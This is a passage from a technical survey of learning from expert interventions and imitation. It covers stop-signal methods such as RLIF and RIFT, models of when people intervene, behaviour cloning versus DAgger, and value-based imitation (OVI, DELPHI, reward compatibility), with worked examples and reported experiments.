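Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used emergency stops to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. Their learner also received a reward, and stopping runs that had gone wrong greatly reduced the number of samples it needed but made its policy slightly worse. The learner in Pronovost and colleagues' work receives no reward, so it has only the stops and whatever it could already do.

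### The policies that avoid stops

As before, $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the expert stops the learner after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy with occupancy $d$ has the stop rate

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

This has the same form as expected reward, with a cost of 1 for each stop, so it is linear in occupancy.

The occupancies of all policies form a convex polytope. At the junction, where the learner makes a single choice, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always go to A, always to B or always to C, and all other policies are mixtures of these. The policies with the lowest stop rate form a face of the polytope. In the triangle, this face can be a corner, an edge or the whole triangle.

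If the expert stops every loss above 0.5, the stop rate is $p_B + p_C$, which is lowest at the corner where the learner always goes to A. If the expert stops only losses above 0.8, the stop rate is $p_C$, which is zero for every policy on the edge between A and B. If the expert tolerates a loss of 1, the stop rate is zero for every policy in the triangle.

Over several steps, the learner may also have to avoid actions that the expert never stops. Suppose the expert allows a fourth road, but it leads to a dead end where the expert stops every action. Pronovost and colleagues show that if at least one policy avoids stops completely, then so does every policy that avoids both the actions the expert stops and the actions that make a later stop inevitable. The stops therefore reduce the problem to a smaller environment that still has no reward.

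### How informative the stops are

Pronovost and colleagues measure this by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \sum_{s,a}\left(d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\right) r^*(s,a).$$

The stops are more informative when this number is smaller. Per trip through the junction, it is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 0.6 for a threshold of 0.8, and 1 if the expert never stops anyone.

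If the expert always takes one particular action in each state and stops the learner for any other, only the expert's own policy avoids stops. Stops then give the learner as much information as a full set of demonstrations. At the other extreme, if the expert stops only one bad action in one state, almost every policy remains possible.

If the number is at most $\epsilon$, every policy on the face is within $\epsilon$ of the best one there, and the learner can pick any of them. Otherwise the learner needs another way to choose, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that none is right for every reward. With a threshold of 0.8, an expert whose rewards are 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C stops the same trips as one whose rewards are 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. A learner that always goes to A loses 0.6 with the first expert, and one that always goes to B loses 0.6 with the second. A learner that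 splits its trips equally between A and B loses 0.3 with either expert.

The learner cannot compute the measure, because it depends on the true reward. It also cannot tell from the expert's silence how much it is still losing. Once the learner goes only to A and B, the expert stays silent whether B is slightly or much worse than A.

Losses too small to cause a stop can also add up over many steps. With a threshold of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, they can total as much as 8.

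### Treating each stop as a penalty

Reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (*RLIF*; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns stops into a reward. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on these rewards.

One argument for learning from interventions is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may brake hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, while one trained to avoid interventions learns to stay out of such situations.

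This means the learner can outperform the expert. Luo and colleagues separate the policy by which the expert acts, $\pi^{\text{exp}}$, from the policy whose values the expert uses to judge the learner, $\pi^{\text{ref}}$. Someone may be clumsy with a joystick and still see clearly when a robot is doing badly. If the expert steps in when an action falls short by more than $\delta$, and would not step in against either policy, the learner's suboptimality is at most

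$$\min\left\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here the values are averages over the start distribution, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two policies. The last term again reflects losses that are each too small to make the expert intervene but add up.

In a simulated walking task, an expert that scored only about 20% of the reference score trained a learner to 103%. This required good judgement about when to intervene. When Luo and colleagues gave the same expert a value function learned from a 60% expert's data, the learner reached 67%. With a value function from a 10% expert's data it reached 34%, and with interventions at random times it reached 19%.

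However, these learners received more than stop signals. The expert could take over for a few steps after intervening, and the learner trained on those steps too. In the walking task, the learner also began with ten recorded runs by a skilled policy. With an expert that scored 110%, even random interventions led to a score of 107%, so the learner probably got much of what it needed from the data it received in addition to the penalties.

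### Choosing with and without a prior policy

Many policies may avoid every stop, and RLIF's penalty treats them all alike. In practice the choice depends on the learning algorithm, which adds a bonus for randomness. Pronovost and colleagues describe this as minimising

$$\mathcal{I}(d) + \omega\,\Psi(d),$$

where $\Psi$ expresses a preference among policies and the positive number $\omega$ sets its strength. As $\omega$ approaches zero, the learner puts avoiding stops first and uses $\Psi$ only to choose among the policies on the face.

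For RLIF, $\Psi$ is the policy's negative entropy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in the limit, RLIF maximises entropy in the reduced environment with a reward of zero everywhere. Their own method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), instead penalises departures from a prior policy $\pi_0$, which the learner may have acquired by imitating demonstrations. In the limit, RIFT also maximises entropy in the reduced environment, but with the reward $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions the prior policy is more likely to take.

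Suppose the prior policy goes to A with probability 0.6, to B with 0.3 and to C with 0.1. This policy is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$. If the expert stops only trips to C, the zero-reward rule splits the trips equally between A and B, which is worth 0.70. The learner now avoids C but does slightly worse than the prior policy, because it loses that policy's preference for A. RIFT keeps the ratio of 0.6 to 0.3, so it goes to A two thirds of the time, which is worth 0.80.

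| Expert stops losses above | Roads left | Largest difference in reward | Zero-reward rule | Prior-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | A and B | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | A, B and C | 1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

When $\omega$ is not close to zero, the bonus for randomness can increase the number of stops. For a single choice, RIFT gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\exp(-\phi(a)/\omega)$, and RLIF uses the same formula with a uniform policy in place of $\pi_0$. If $\omega = 1$ and the expert stops only C, RLIF goes to C 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the prior policy and 4% for RIFT. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's stop rate is never higher than the prior policy's, whatever the value of $\omega$, but this guarantee does not cover the true reward.

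Over several steps, the zero-reward rule favours places where the learner can take many different actions without a stop signal, rather than choosing evenly, because it maximises only randomness. Suppose one road leads to a yard with ten permitted actions, another leads to a bridge with only one, and the run ends after one action in either place. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner chooses the yard 89% of the time, even if the task is to cross the bridge.

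Neither method recovers $r^*$. Luo and colleagues illustrate this for RLIF on a 6-by-6 grid, where the learner's policy matched the optimal one along the route from start to goal but its value function differed from the true one. RIFT's reward, $\log \pi_0$, comes from the learner's prior policy, so it helps only if that policy already contains some knowledge of the task. If the prior policy had given B a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.3, RIFT would go to B two thirds of the time and earn an average reward of 0.60, less than the zero-reward rule's 0.70.

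A learner that only knows which roads to avoid can't adapt when the roads' destinations change, either. At the rebuilt junction, where road 1 leads to C and road 3 to A, RIFT's policy from the original junction is worth only 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the unimproved prior policy. RIFT's policy still favours road 1 and never takes road 3.

### Updating the prior policy

RIFT trains the learner by reinforcement learning, with an average reward at each step of

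$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

The first term is the penalty for stops, and the second discourages actions that the new policy $\pi$ takes more often than the prior policy did. The logarithm, averaged over the learner's choices in a state, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero only if they assign the same probabilities to actions in that state. Pronovost and colleagues optimize this objective with residual Q-learning, which adds a new reward to whatever reward would explain the prior policy. The learner doesn't need to know the older reward, and it can reuse data from earlier runs.

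They also ask when penalising stops brings the learner closer to the expert. For a small penalty, this happens if

$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\left(d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{E}(s,a)\right) > 0,$$

where $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{E}$ are the learner's and the expert's occupancies. By linearity, the left-hand side is the learner's stop rate minus the rate at which the expert would have been stopped for its own behaviour. So even crude stops are useful at first, provided they fall more often on the learner than they would on the expert. The result holds for small changes and doesn't promise that the learner will end up with the expert's policy.

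If the learner treats an expert's stop as a point after which no more reward was possible, its target for the value of the last action is just the penalty for the stop. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with the penalty set to zero, which should have left the prior policy unchanged. The learner still changed its behavior to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore had the learner estimate the value of what would have followed if the run had continued, and add that to the penalty.

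### Tests with simulated experts

Pronovost and colleagues compared RLIF and RIFT in three standard simulations, using stops alone. The expert was a policy trained on the true reward, and the prior policies imitated it with varying success. RIFT did better than RLIF in all three, especially when the prior policy was good and the stops were uninformative.

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Success means a total reward of at least 200, and the expert's threshold was 5, 3 or 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a reward of 200 by one step lowers its value by only about 2, so an expert with a threshold of 3 or 5 could watch the craft hover indefinitely without objecting to any single step.

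When the expert stopped only fast descents close to the ground, RLIF hovered away from it to avoid being stopped, and its behaviour varied a lot between training runs. RIFT landed under the same rule. When the expert instead stopped the craft based on its horizontal motion, RIFT sometimes crashed, because the stops gave it no information about hitting the ground too hard.

In Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to move forward fast. RLIF learned to bounce up and down while creeping forward, and RIFT ran faster. The results in Bipedal Walker followed the same pattern across several thresholds.

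Pronovost and colleagues attribute RIFT's advantage to the task knowledge in the prior policy. If they are right, RIFT should fail when the prior policy contains no information beyond what the stops provide. To test this, they trained a prior policy from scratch on the stop signal alone. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT left that rate nearly unchanged, which supports their explanation.

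RIFT also did well when the expert's stops would have ruled out some of the expert's own landings. In that case, it approached the pad more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for another attempt. The setting for $\omega$ made little difference, since values within one or two orders of magnitude of each other gave nearly the best results.

A follow-up experiment in Lunar Lander used a less reliable expert, who pressed the stop button late, missed some mistakes, or stopped runs that were going well.

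| Stop signal | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 80% of due stops missed | 31% | 99% |
| 99% of due stops missed | 20% | 95% |
| False stop in 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| False stop in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Most of the figures for RLIF have margins of error of around 15 to 25 percentage points, but the effect of long delays is still clear. The simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so a 32-step delay lasts about two thirds of a second, and a person could easily take that long to react. RLIF then penalises whatever the learner happened to be doing when the stop arrived.

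Missed stops did little harm to RIFT because they only make the average penalty smaller. False stops are worse because they end the run and hide everything that would have come next. If nearly every good run ends early, the learner rarely practises landing, and the prior policy can't make up for that.

All of these experiments used simulated experts, which Pronovost and colleagues chose so that they could control exactly when stops occurred. The learners trained for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person about 14 hours to watch at 50 steps per second. Supervision may therefore demand a lot of an expert, even though each stop takes little effort.

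Luo and colleagues did use a human operator. Their robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 test attempts after 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time. The operator could steer the robot as well as interrupt it, so these results don't show how well the robot would learn if the operator could only stop it.

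### Learning from silence and timing

An expert who watches without interfering is also providing information. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough and takes over as soon as the learner leaves that set. The learner gives each combination a cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and tries to satisfy two conditions:

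$$Q_\theta(s,a) \leq B \;\text{ if good enough}, \qquad Q_\theta(s,a) > B \;\text{ if bad}.$$

The learner treats the last few steps before the expert takes over as bad, and other steps without intervention as good enough. It uses these labels to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. This requires much less information than finding the full value function, but it does not rank the acceptable behaviours.

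A method that learns from takeovers needs a rule for how many of the steps before a takeover to count as bad. RLIF penalises only the last step and relies on reinforcement learning to carry the penalty back to earlier ones. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) used a small robot car and marked the last 15 steps as bad, or about three metres of driving, because the car planned that far ahead.

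With a human supervisor, this car learned to take a sharp corner without collisions after 311 steps of human control. A method that learned only from the human's actions during takeovers needed 223 steps, but the car weaved jerkily because the training data was mostly emergency manoeuvres. Counting the stretches without takeovers as approval made the steering smoother, reducing the jerkiness score from 0.0217 to 0.0135, compared with 0.0114 for the human.

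Spencer and colleagues also found that a stricter expert isn't always a better teacher. In simulation, the learner made the smallest errors with an intermediate threshold. A very strict expert took over so often that the learner saw too few different situations, and a very lenient one taught it almost nothing. In Pronovost and colleagues' geometric analysis, by contrast, a lower, stricter threshold can only shrink the set of policies that avoid stops. But their analysis covers what the stops would reveal if the learner could try everything, and a strict expert may prevent that.

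### Why a person steps in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene in more detail. A person supervising a robot often has to act before seeing the robot's next move, so the decision depends on what the person expects. If the person would take action $a$, the probability of stepping in is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\left[Q(s,a')\right] - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

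Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the person's mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the decision, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose that at the junction $c$ is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.2, and the person would go to A. If the person expects the learner to choose like the prior policy, whose average reward is 0.72, the probability of an intervention is 14%. It rises to 99% if the person expects the learner to go to C, and drops to about 1% if the person expects A. These probabilities don't depend on what the learner was about to do, so a learner that treats every intervention as a judgment of its next action will sometimes conclude that a good action was bad.

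If the expert does see the choice before reacting, the same kind of noise lets the learner measure the reward. Suppose the probability of a stop is $\Phi((\text{loss} - c)/\sigma)$, and the expert stops about 1% of trips to A, 69% of trips to B and 99% of trips to C. Inverting $\Phi$ and multiplying by $\sigma$ gives losses that differ by 0.6 between A and B and by 1 between A and C. The learner doesn't need to know $c$, which cancels, but does need to know $\sigma$, just as it needed $\beta$ to interpret a noisy expert's choices. If the expert had a sharp threshold, the learner could find out only which trips lose more than that threshold.

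Even so, stops of this kind reveal only differences between action values in the same state, so they leave open the same potential shaping as a soft-optimal expert's whole policy does. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses actions soft-optimally with $\beta = 1$, so that differences between action values equal differences between the log probabilities of the person's choices. The learner can then fit the person's policy and mental model directly, without estimating a reward.

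In their study, ten people supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a matching hole, and intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted the timing of these interventions better than a neural network trained on the same people's earlier ones. But Korkmaz and Bıyık chose $c$ and $\sigma$ separately for each task, so the fitted values don't measure how much people in general mind intervening. Their model also uses only the current state, but they point out that a person may wait to see whether a robot can recover from a failure.

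*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) allows for this kind of waiting. In its model, the expert steps in when the accumulated error passes a threshold, or immediately if a single error is large enough. The time before an intervention therefore gives the learner information about the size of its errors. With a threshold of 1, a learner that errs by 0.1 per step can continue for about ten steps, and one that errs by 0.5 per step for about two. However, a distracted expert has a higher threshold, so the learner can't tell from timing alone whether an intervention after ten steps came from an attentive expert watching small errors or an inattentive one watching large errors.

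Studies suggest that people react to more than the latest action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants stepped in when they thought a simulated robot was failing or making too little progress, which they could judge only over several steps. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that people's decisions to correct a robot depended on its path so far as well as its current state, and that several features of its motion predicted the timing better than a single measure of how well it was behaving. Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished. By then, where they took hold of it usually revealed the goal, and the timing added little information.

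A learner that trusts every intervention can fail when some are late or inaccurate. In *GAINS* (2026), RLIF did poorly at plugging in a USB connector, probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and the task left little room for error. The paper's own method tracks a range of possible values for each action and explores cautiously, so a single misplaced intervention has less influence. Its success rate passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes of training.

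## Acting well without knowing the reward

A learner does not find out what the task is by avoiding stops. In RIFT, that knowledge came from a prior policy, which the learner may have acquired by copying demonstrations. A learner can also rely on copying alone, without ever estimating a reward. Its only aim is then to collect as much true reward as the expert does.

### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy the expert. The learner receives $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each and searches a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies for one that predicts the expert's action in every recorded state. It needs no further access to the expert and no knowledge of the transitions.

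The classical worry is that small errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth 1 each, and the learner gets 1% of its actions wrong in the states the expert visits. If it can recover from each mistake at the next step, it loses 1 on average. If a mistake leads to states that no recording covers, and it earns nothing from then on, it loses about 37 on average.

Let $R$ be the largest total reward possible in a run of $H$ steps, and let $L$ be the learner's error rate in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by an amount of order $RHL$. If every step can be worth 1, then $R = H$, and for a fixed error rate the shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps.

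DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, deals with this through interaction. The learner runs its own policy, the expert names the action it would have taken in each state the learner visits, and the learner trains on these answers. It therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, which may lead to states that the expert's recordings never show.

How much this helps depends on how costly a single mistake is when the expert takes over right after it:

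$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\left(Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\right).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ at step $h$ and letting the expert finish the run. A good driver loses only a few minutes after a wrong turn in a town, so $\mu$ is small. If the car goes off a bridge, even the best driver can't recover, and $\mu$ may be as large as $R$. DAgger's loss is at most of the order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$, while the classical bound for behaviour cloning has $R$ in place of $\mu$.

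### Why the advantage of interaction can vanish

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the classical analysis of cloning is too pessimistic. They count the runs in which the learner ever departs from the expert, rather than the wrong actions at each step. Only runs with a departure can lose reward, and each loses at most $R$.

A departure is also equally likely along the expert's runs and the learner's, because the two behave identically until the first departure and so reach the same states with the same probabilities. Recordings of the expert therefore give the right estimate of how often the learner will go wrong when it acts alone.

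A simple learner shows why the number of steps does not matter. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner keeps only the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than 5% of runs matches all $n$ recordings with probability at most $0.95^n$. With a million candidates, about 330 recordings are enough to eliminate all such policies with 95% confidence. The learner then loses at most 5% of $R$, however many steps a run has.

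Foster and colleagues prove a more general result for the form of behaviour cloning that most people use, in which the learner maximises the probability it assigns to the recorded actions. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \leq \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The constant is larger, so the same guarantee takes about 2,800 recordings, but the number of steps again matters only through $R$. In one problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method loses at least on the order of $H/n$, even if it can query the expert, it knows the transitions, and each mistake lowers the total reward by only 1. So no interactive method can beat cloning for every class of policies.

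Interaction can still help for some policy classes. If the learner must learn a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, and a version of DAgger improves on cloning by replacing $R$ with $\mu$ in the error bound. Most practical learners use one network for all steps, so this case is less common than the older theory suggests.

Noisy experts are harder to copy. The loss from cloning them shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings, so halving the loss takes four times as many recordings. Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods face the same limit in the worst case. The expert's randomness matters only as far as it affects the reward.

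Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained networks to copy an expert in a walking simulation and in the Atari game Beamrider, for runs of different lengths, and scaled the rewards so the expert's total stayed the same. The loss did not grow noticeably with the length of the run. The loss did grow in a task where the learner had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, but longer sequences also require a more complex policy.

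A learner can also gain by visiting states the expert never visits. Foster and colleagues add to their two-policy example a state where the expert's action would reveal which policy it follows. Recordings of the expert never include this state, and DAgger doesn't seek it out, because it only queries the expert in states that its attempts at copying happen to reach. A learner that deliberately goes there finds the right policy after a few runs.

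### When the expert's policy is too complex to copy

All of this assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy, or something very close to it. A small network that learns from a much larger one may not be able to represent that policy. Viano and colleagues ask whether it is enough to represent the value of the expert's actions.

In one of their examples, the learner sees a string of $n$ bits and can choose between two safe actions and one unsafe one. Some complicated rule turns the string into 0 or 1, and the expert uses the result to decide which safe action to take. Both are worth the same, so the action values don't depend on the rule. A policy class that covers every such expert needs at least $2^n - n - 1$ bits to specify one of its members, which for $n = 20$ is over a million. A class of value functions with two adjustable numbers covers them all. (The learner could also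 take the same safe action every time, so the example is about how hard the expert is to copy, not how hard the task is.)

The link between these values and the learner's loss is the performance difference identity:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s d_h^\pi(s)\sum_a\left(\pi_{E,h}(a \mid s) - \pi_h(a \mid s)\right)Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a),$$

where $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the learner is in state $s$ at step $h$. To see why it holds, imagine that the learner controls the first few steps of a run and the expert finishes it. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected reward by the difference between the learner's and the expert's average action value in the states the learner has reached. Adding up these changes, one step at a time, turns a run by the expert into a run by the learner.

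The identity weights states by how often the learner visits them, while recordings show the states the expert visits. A learner that can ask what the expert would do in the states the learner itself reaches can estimate each term for any candidate value function, without seeing a reward.

### Learning one step at a time

Viano and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation). The learner has a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate value functions that includes the expert's, but doesn't know which one is the expert's. It therefore looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate.

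It begins with the first step, samples starting states $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and asks for the expert's action $a_i$ in each. Its initial policy $\pi^1$ chooses at random. In round $k$, it finds the candidate under which the expert beats its current policy by the most:

$$Q^k = \arg\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(Q(s_i,a_i) - \sum_a \pi^k(a \mid s_i)\,Q(s_i,a)\right).$$

It then moves its policy towards the actions that this candidate rates highly:

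$$\pi^{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi^k(a \mid s)\exp\left(\eta\, Q^k(s,a)\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. After $K$ rounds, the average of the policies becomes the learner's final policy for the first step. The learner uses it to reach states at the second step, asks the expert there and repeats the procedure.

The order matters because the states the learner reaches at one step depend only on its policies for earlier steps. Once those are fixed, it can improve its policy for the current step without changing which states it should ask the expert about. If it adjusted all the steps together, each change would shift the states it reaches at later steps and make the expert's earlier answers less relevant.

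Suppose the learner has two candidate rewards at the junction. One gives A, B and C values of 1, 0.4 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.4 and 1. The expert answers "A". Compared with a random choice, the expert does 0.53 better under the first candidate and 0.47 worse under the second, so the learner uses the first to adjust its policy. With $\eta = 1$, the learner goes to A 52% of the time after one adjustment and 95% after five, the same probabilities as for soft-optimal experts with $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$.

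To bring its loss below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, OVI needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5R^4\log|\mathcal{A}|\,\log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4}$$

expert queries, ignoring other logarithms, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The bound depends on the number of candidate value functions but not on the complexity of the expert's policy. The price is steep in other respects, since halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 16. If any average of two candidates is also a candidate, the bound falls to the order of $H^3R^2\log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$.

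A variant called OVI+ achieves that lower number of expert queries for any finite class by reusing the expert's answers in every round. It still needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs of its own, which is a good tradeoff if the learner practises in a simulator and the expert is a person. Another variant reduces both numbers to the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, but it has to go through the candidate functions one by one, which is impractical for a neural network.

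### Why recordings are not enough

A learner that can represent only the expert's values can't replace these queries with recordings. Viano and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated using two roads to the same destination. One road is direct, and the second forks into a branch with no penalty and a branch with a penalty of 1. The expert always takes the direct road, but both roads have the same value to it because it would choose the penalty-free branch at the fork.

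The learner's two candidate value functions differ only in which branch of the fork incurs no loss. Both give the two roads equal value, so a learner that derives its policy from them takes each road half the time. The recordings never include the fork, so the learner has to guess which branch to take there. For at least one of the two candidates, its average loss is a quarter or more, however many recordings it has.

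A learner could avoid this by remembering which road the expert took. The general proof therefore uses many starting points, most of which come up rarely, and gives each its own pair of roads. At a starting point missing from the recordings, the learner doesn't know which road is direct. With $X$ rare starting points, the learner needs more than $X/(32\epsilon)$ recorded runs to guarantee an average loss below $\epsilon$. For $X = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is over 300 runs, even though the class contains only two value functions.

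An interactive learner needs the expert's answer at only one decision point, and any one will do, because the same action avoids a penalty at all of them. With that answer, the learner can act well on whichever path it follows.

The result doesn't rule out learning from recordings when the expert's behaviour covers enough situations. If the expert sometimes took the detour, the recordings would show the right branch. Viano and colleagues prove a guarantee for an offline method, SPOIL, under a condition of this kind, but they don't consider it easy to satisfy in practice.

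### Why knowing the reward may not be enough

One might expect the learner to do better if it can represent the true reward instead of the expert's values. Viano and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the reward class contains only the true reward, so the learner knows the reward from the start but doesn't know the transitions.

Suppose there are again 1,000 rare starting points, each with two roads. One road leads to a place worth 1 and the other to a place worth 0, but which road is better varies between starting points. Knowing what the places are worth therefore doesn't help the learner choose a road. It can ask the expert or try a road itself, but either way it learns only about its current starting point. To keep its average loss below $\epsilon$, it needs at least $X/(8\epsilon)$ runs, which is 1,250 when $X = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

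With the expert's value function, the learner would know which road to take. But a class with a value function for every possible arrangement of the roads would have $2^{1000}$ members, so the example doesn't contradict OVI's guarantee. The reward and the expert's values contain different information, because the values also depend on where actions lead. A learner that has only the reward must find out separately where the roads lead. If it also had a map, it could compute the best choice everywhere without asking the expert.

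### Copying with a smaller network

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard control tasks. The expert in each was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Learners that relied on recordings received ten expert runs, and interactive learners had ten rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's runs. Every result is an average over 50 random seeds. To compare the tasks, they scaled the scores so that the expert's return counted as 1 and a very bad policy's as 0.

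| Task | Expert's return | Return counted as 0 | What helped most with small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 8 | Learning values |
| Acrobot | −77.1 | −500 | Learning values |
| Lunar Lander | 270 | −600 | Interaction |
| Pendulum | −176.6 | −1,650 | Interaction |

Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, as the results of Foster and colleagues would suggest. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI still performed well with two neurons per layer. SPOIL, which learns values from recordings, generally got worse faster than OVI.

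The tested version of OVI differs from the one in the proofs. It used one policy for all steps and trained on the expert's runs as well as its own, which improved the results. Each round had 50 policy updates, whereas the proof requires about 580,000 at every step for a problem with ten steps, five actions and a tolerance of 10% of the largest total reward. The experiments therefore support the idea of learning values through interaction more than they support the exact theory.

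In another test, built from many copies of the fork example, OVI's loss fell much faster than DAgger's, even though OVI's routes stayed as different from the expert's as they had been at the start. DAgger's routes became more similar to the expert's, but much of what it learned was to copy choices that didn't affect the reward.

Viano and colleagues suggest language models as an application, with a large model as the expert and a smaller one as the learner. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token, a word or part of a word. Some methods that learn a reward for complete answers have to search all possible answers, whose number grows exponentially with length. OVI would instead choose one token at a time, if the learner can represent how likely the expert is to finish correctly from any partial answer. Viano and colleagues leave open how well this would work in practice.

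### When the learner can see rewards

The learner needs less help from the expert if it also observes the reward for each step. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the learner sees these rewards and can return to the state it has just left, so it can try several actions there. It also knows $d$ features $\varphi(s)$ of each state $s$, and the value of letting the expert continue from $s$ is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta^\top\varphi(s)$, with unknown weights $\theta$.

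For the right weights, the expert's action $a$ in any state must satisfy

$$r(s,a) + \theta^\top\left(\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s')] - \varphi(s)\right) = 0.$$

A state's value must equal the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. The learner can check this equation for any action by trying the action repeatedly and averaging the results.

The algorithm, DELPHI, starts with the most optimistic weights that fit everything the expert has said so far. In each state, the learner takes any action for which the equation holds. If it reaches a state where no action fits, the weights must be wrong, because with the correct weights the equation holds for at least the expert's action. The learner asks the expert only in such a state. The answer gives it a new linear equation for the weights, independent of the earlier ones, and at most $d+1$ such equations are possible. With 20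 features and exact averages, the learner therefore asks at most 21 questions, however long the runs are.

If the learner completes enough runs without finding a contradiction, its weights correctly predict what its own policy earns. Because the learner always chose the most optimistic weights, its policy earns at least as much as the expert does, apart from a small error.

When the learner estimates the averages, it makes on the order of $d\log(B/\epsilon)$ queries, where $B$ is an upper bound on the length of $\theta$. It also needs a number of trial steps that grows with $d^2H^5|\mathcal{A}|B^4/\epsilon^4$. Without an expert, it could need exponentially many. Amortila and colleagues prove that any learner with a polynomial number of trial steps needs at least about $\sqrt{d}$ queries.

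For OVI, the expert's answers are the only evidence of what is good. DELPHI gets that evidence from the rewards and uses the expert only to correct its estimate when the estimate fails.

### Grading rewards by how well they fit

When a learner has to act in a new environment where it can't consult the expert, copied actions may not work, and the expert's values still reflect the old environment's transitions. The learner can, however, carry over a set of rewards that would explain the expert's behaviour.

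The feasible reward set accepts or rejects each reward outright. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, grade rewards instead, by how much the expert would lose if a given reward $r$ were the true one:

$$J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r).$$

Here $J^*(r)$ is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve under $r$, and $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ is what the expert's policy achieves. The smaller the difference, the more compatible $r$ is with the expert's behaviour. If the expert always goes to A, rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C give a difference of 0. Rewards of 0.99, 1 and 0 give 0.01, and rewards of 0, 1 and 0 give 1. The feasible set excludes both the second and third reward functions, although the expert's policy is within 0.01 of optimal under the second.

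Grading also makes learning possible in much larger environments. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. To grade a reward, the learner only has to estimate two numbers for it. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

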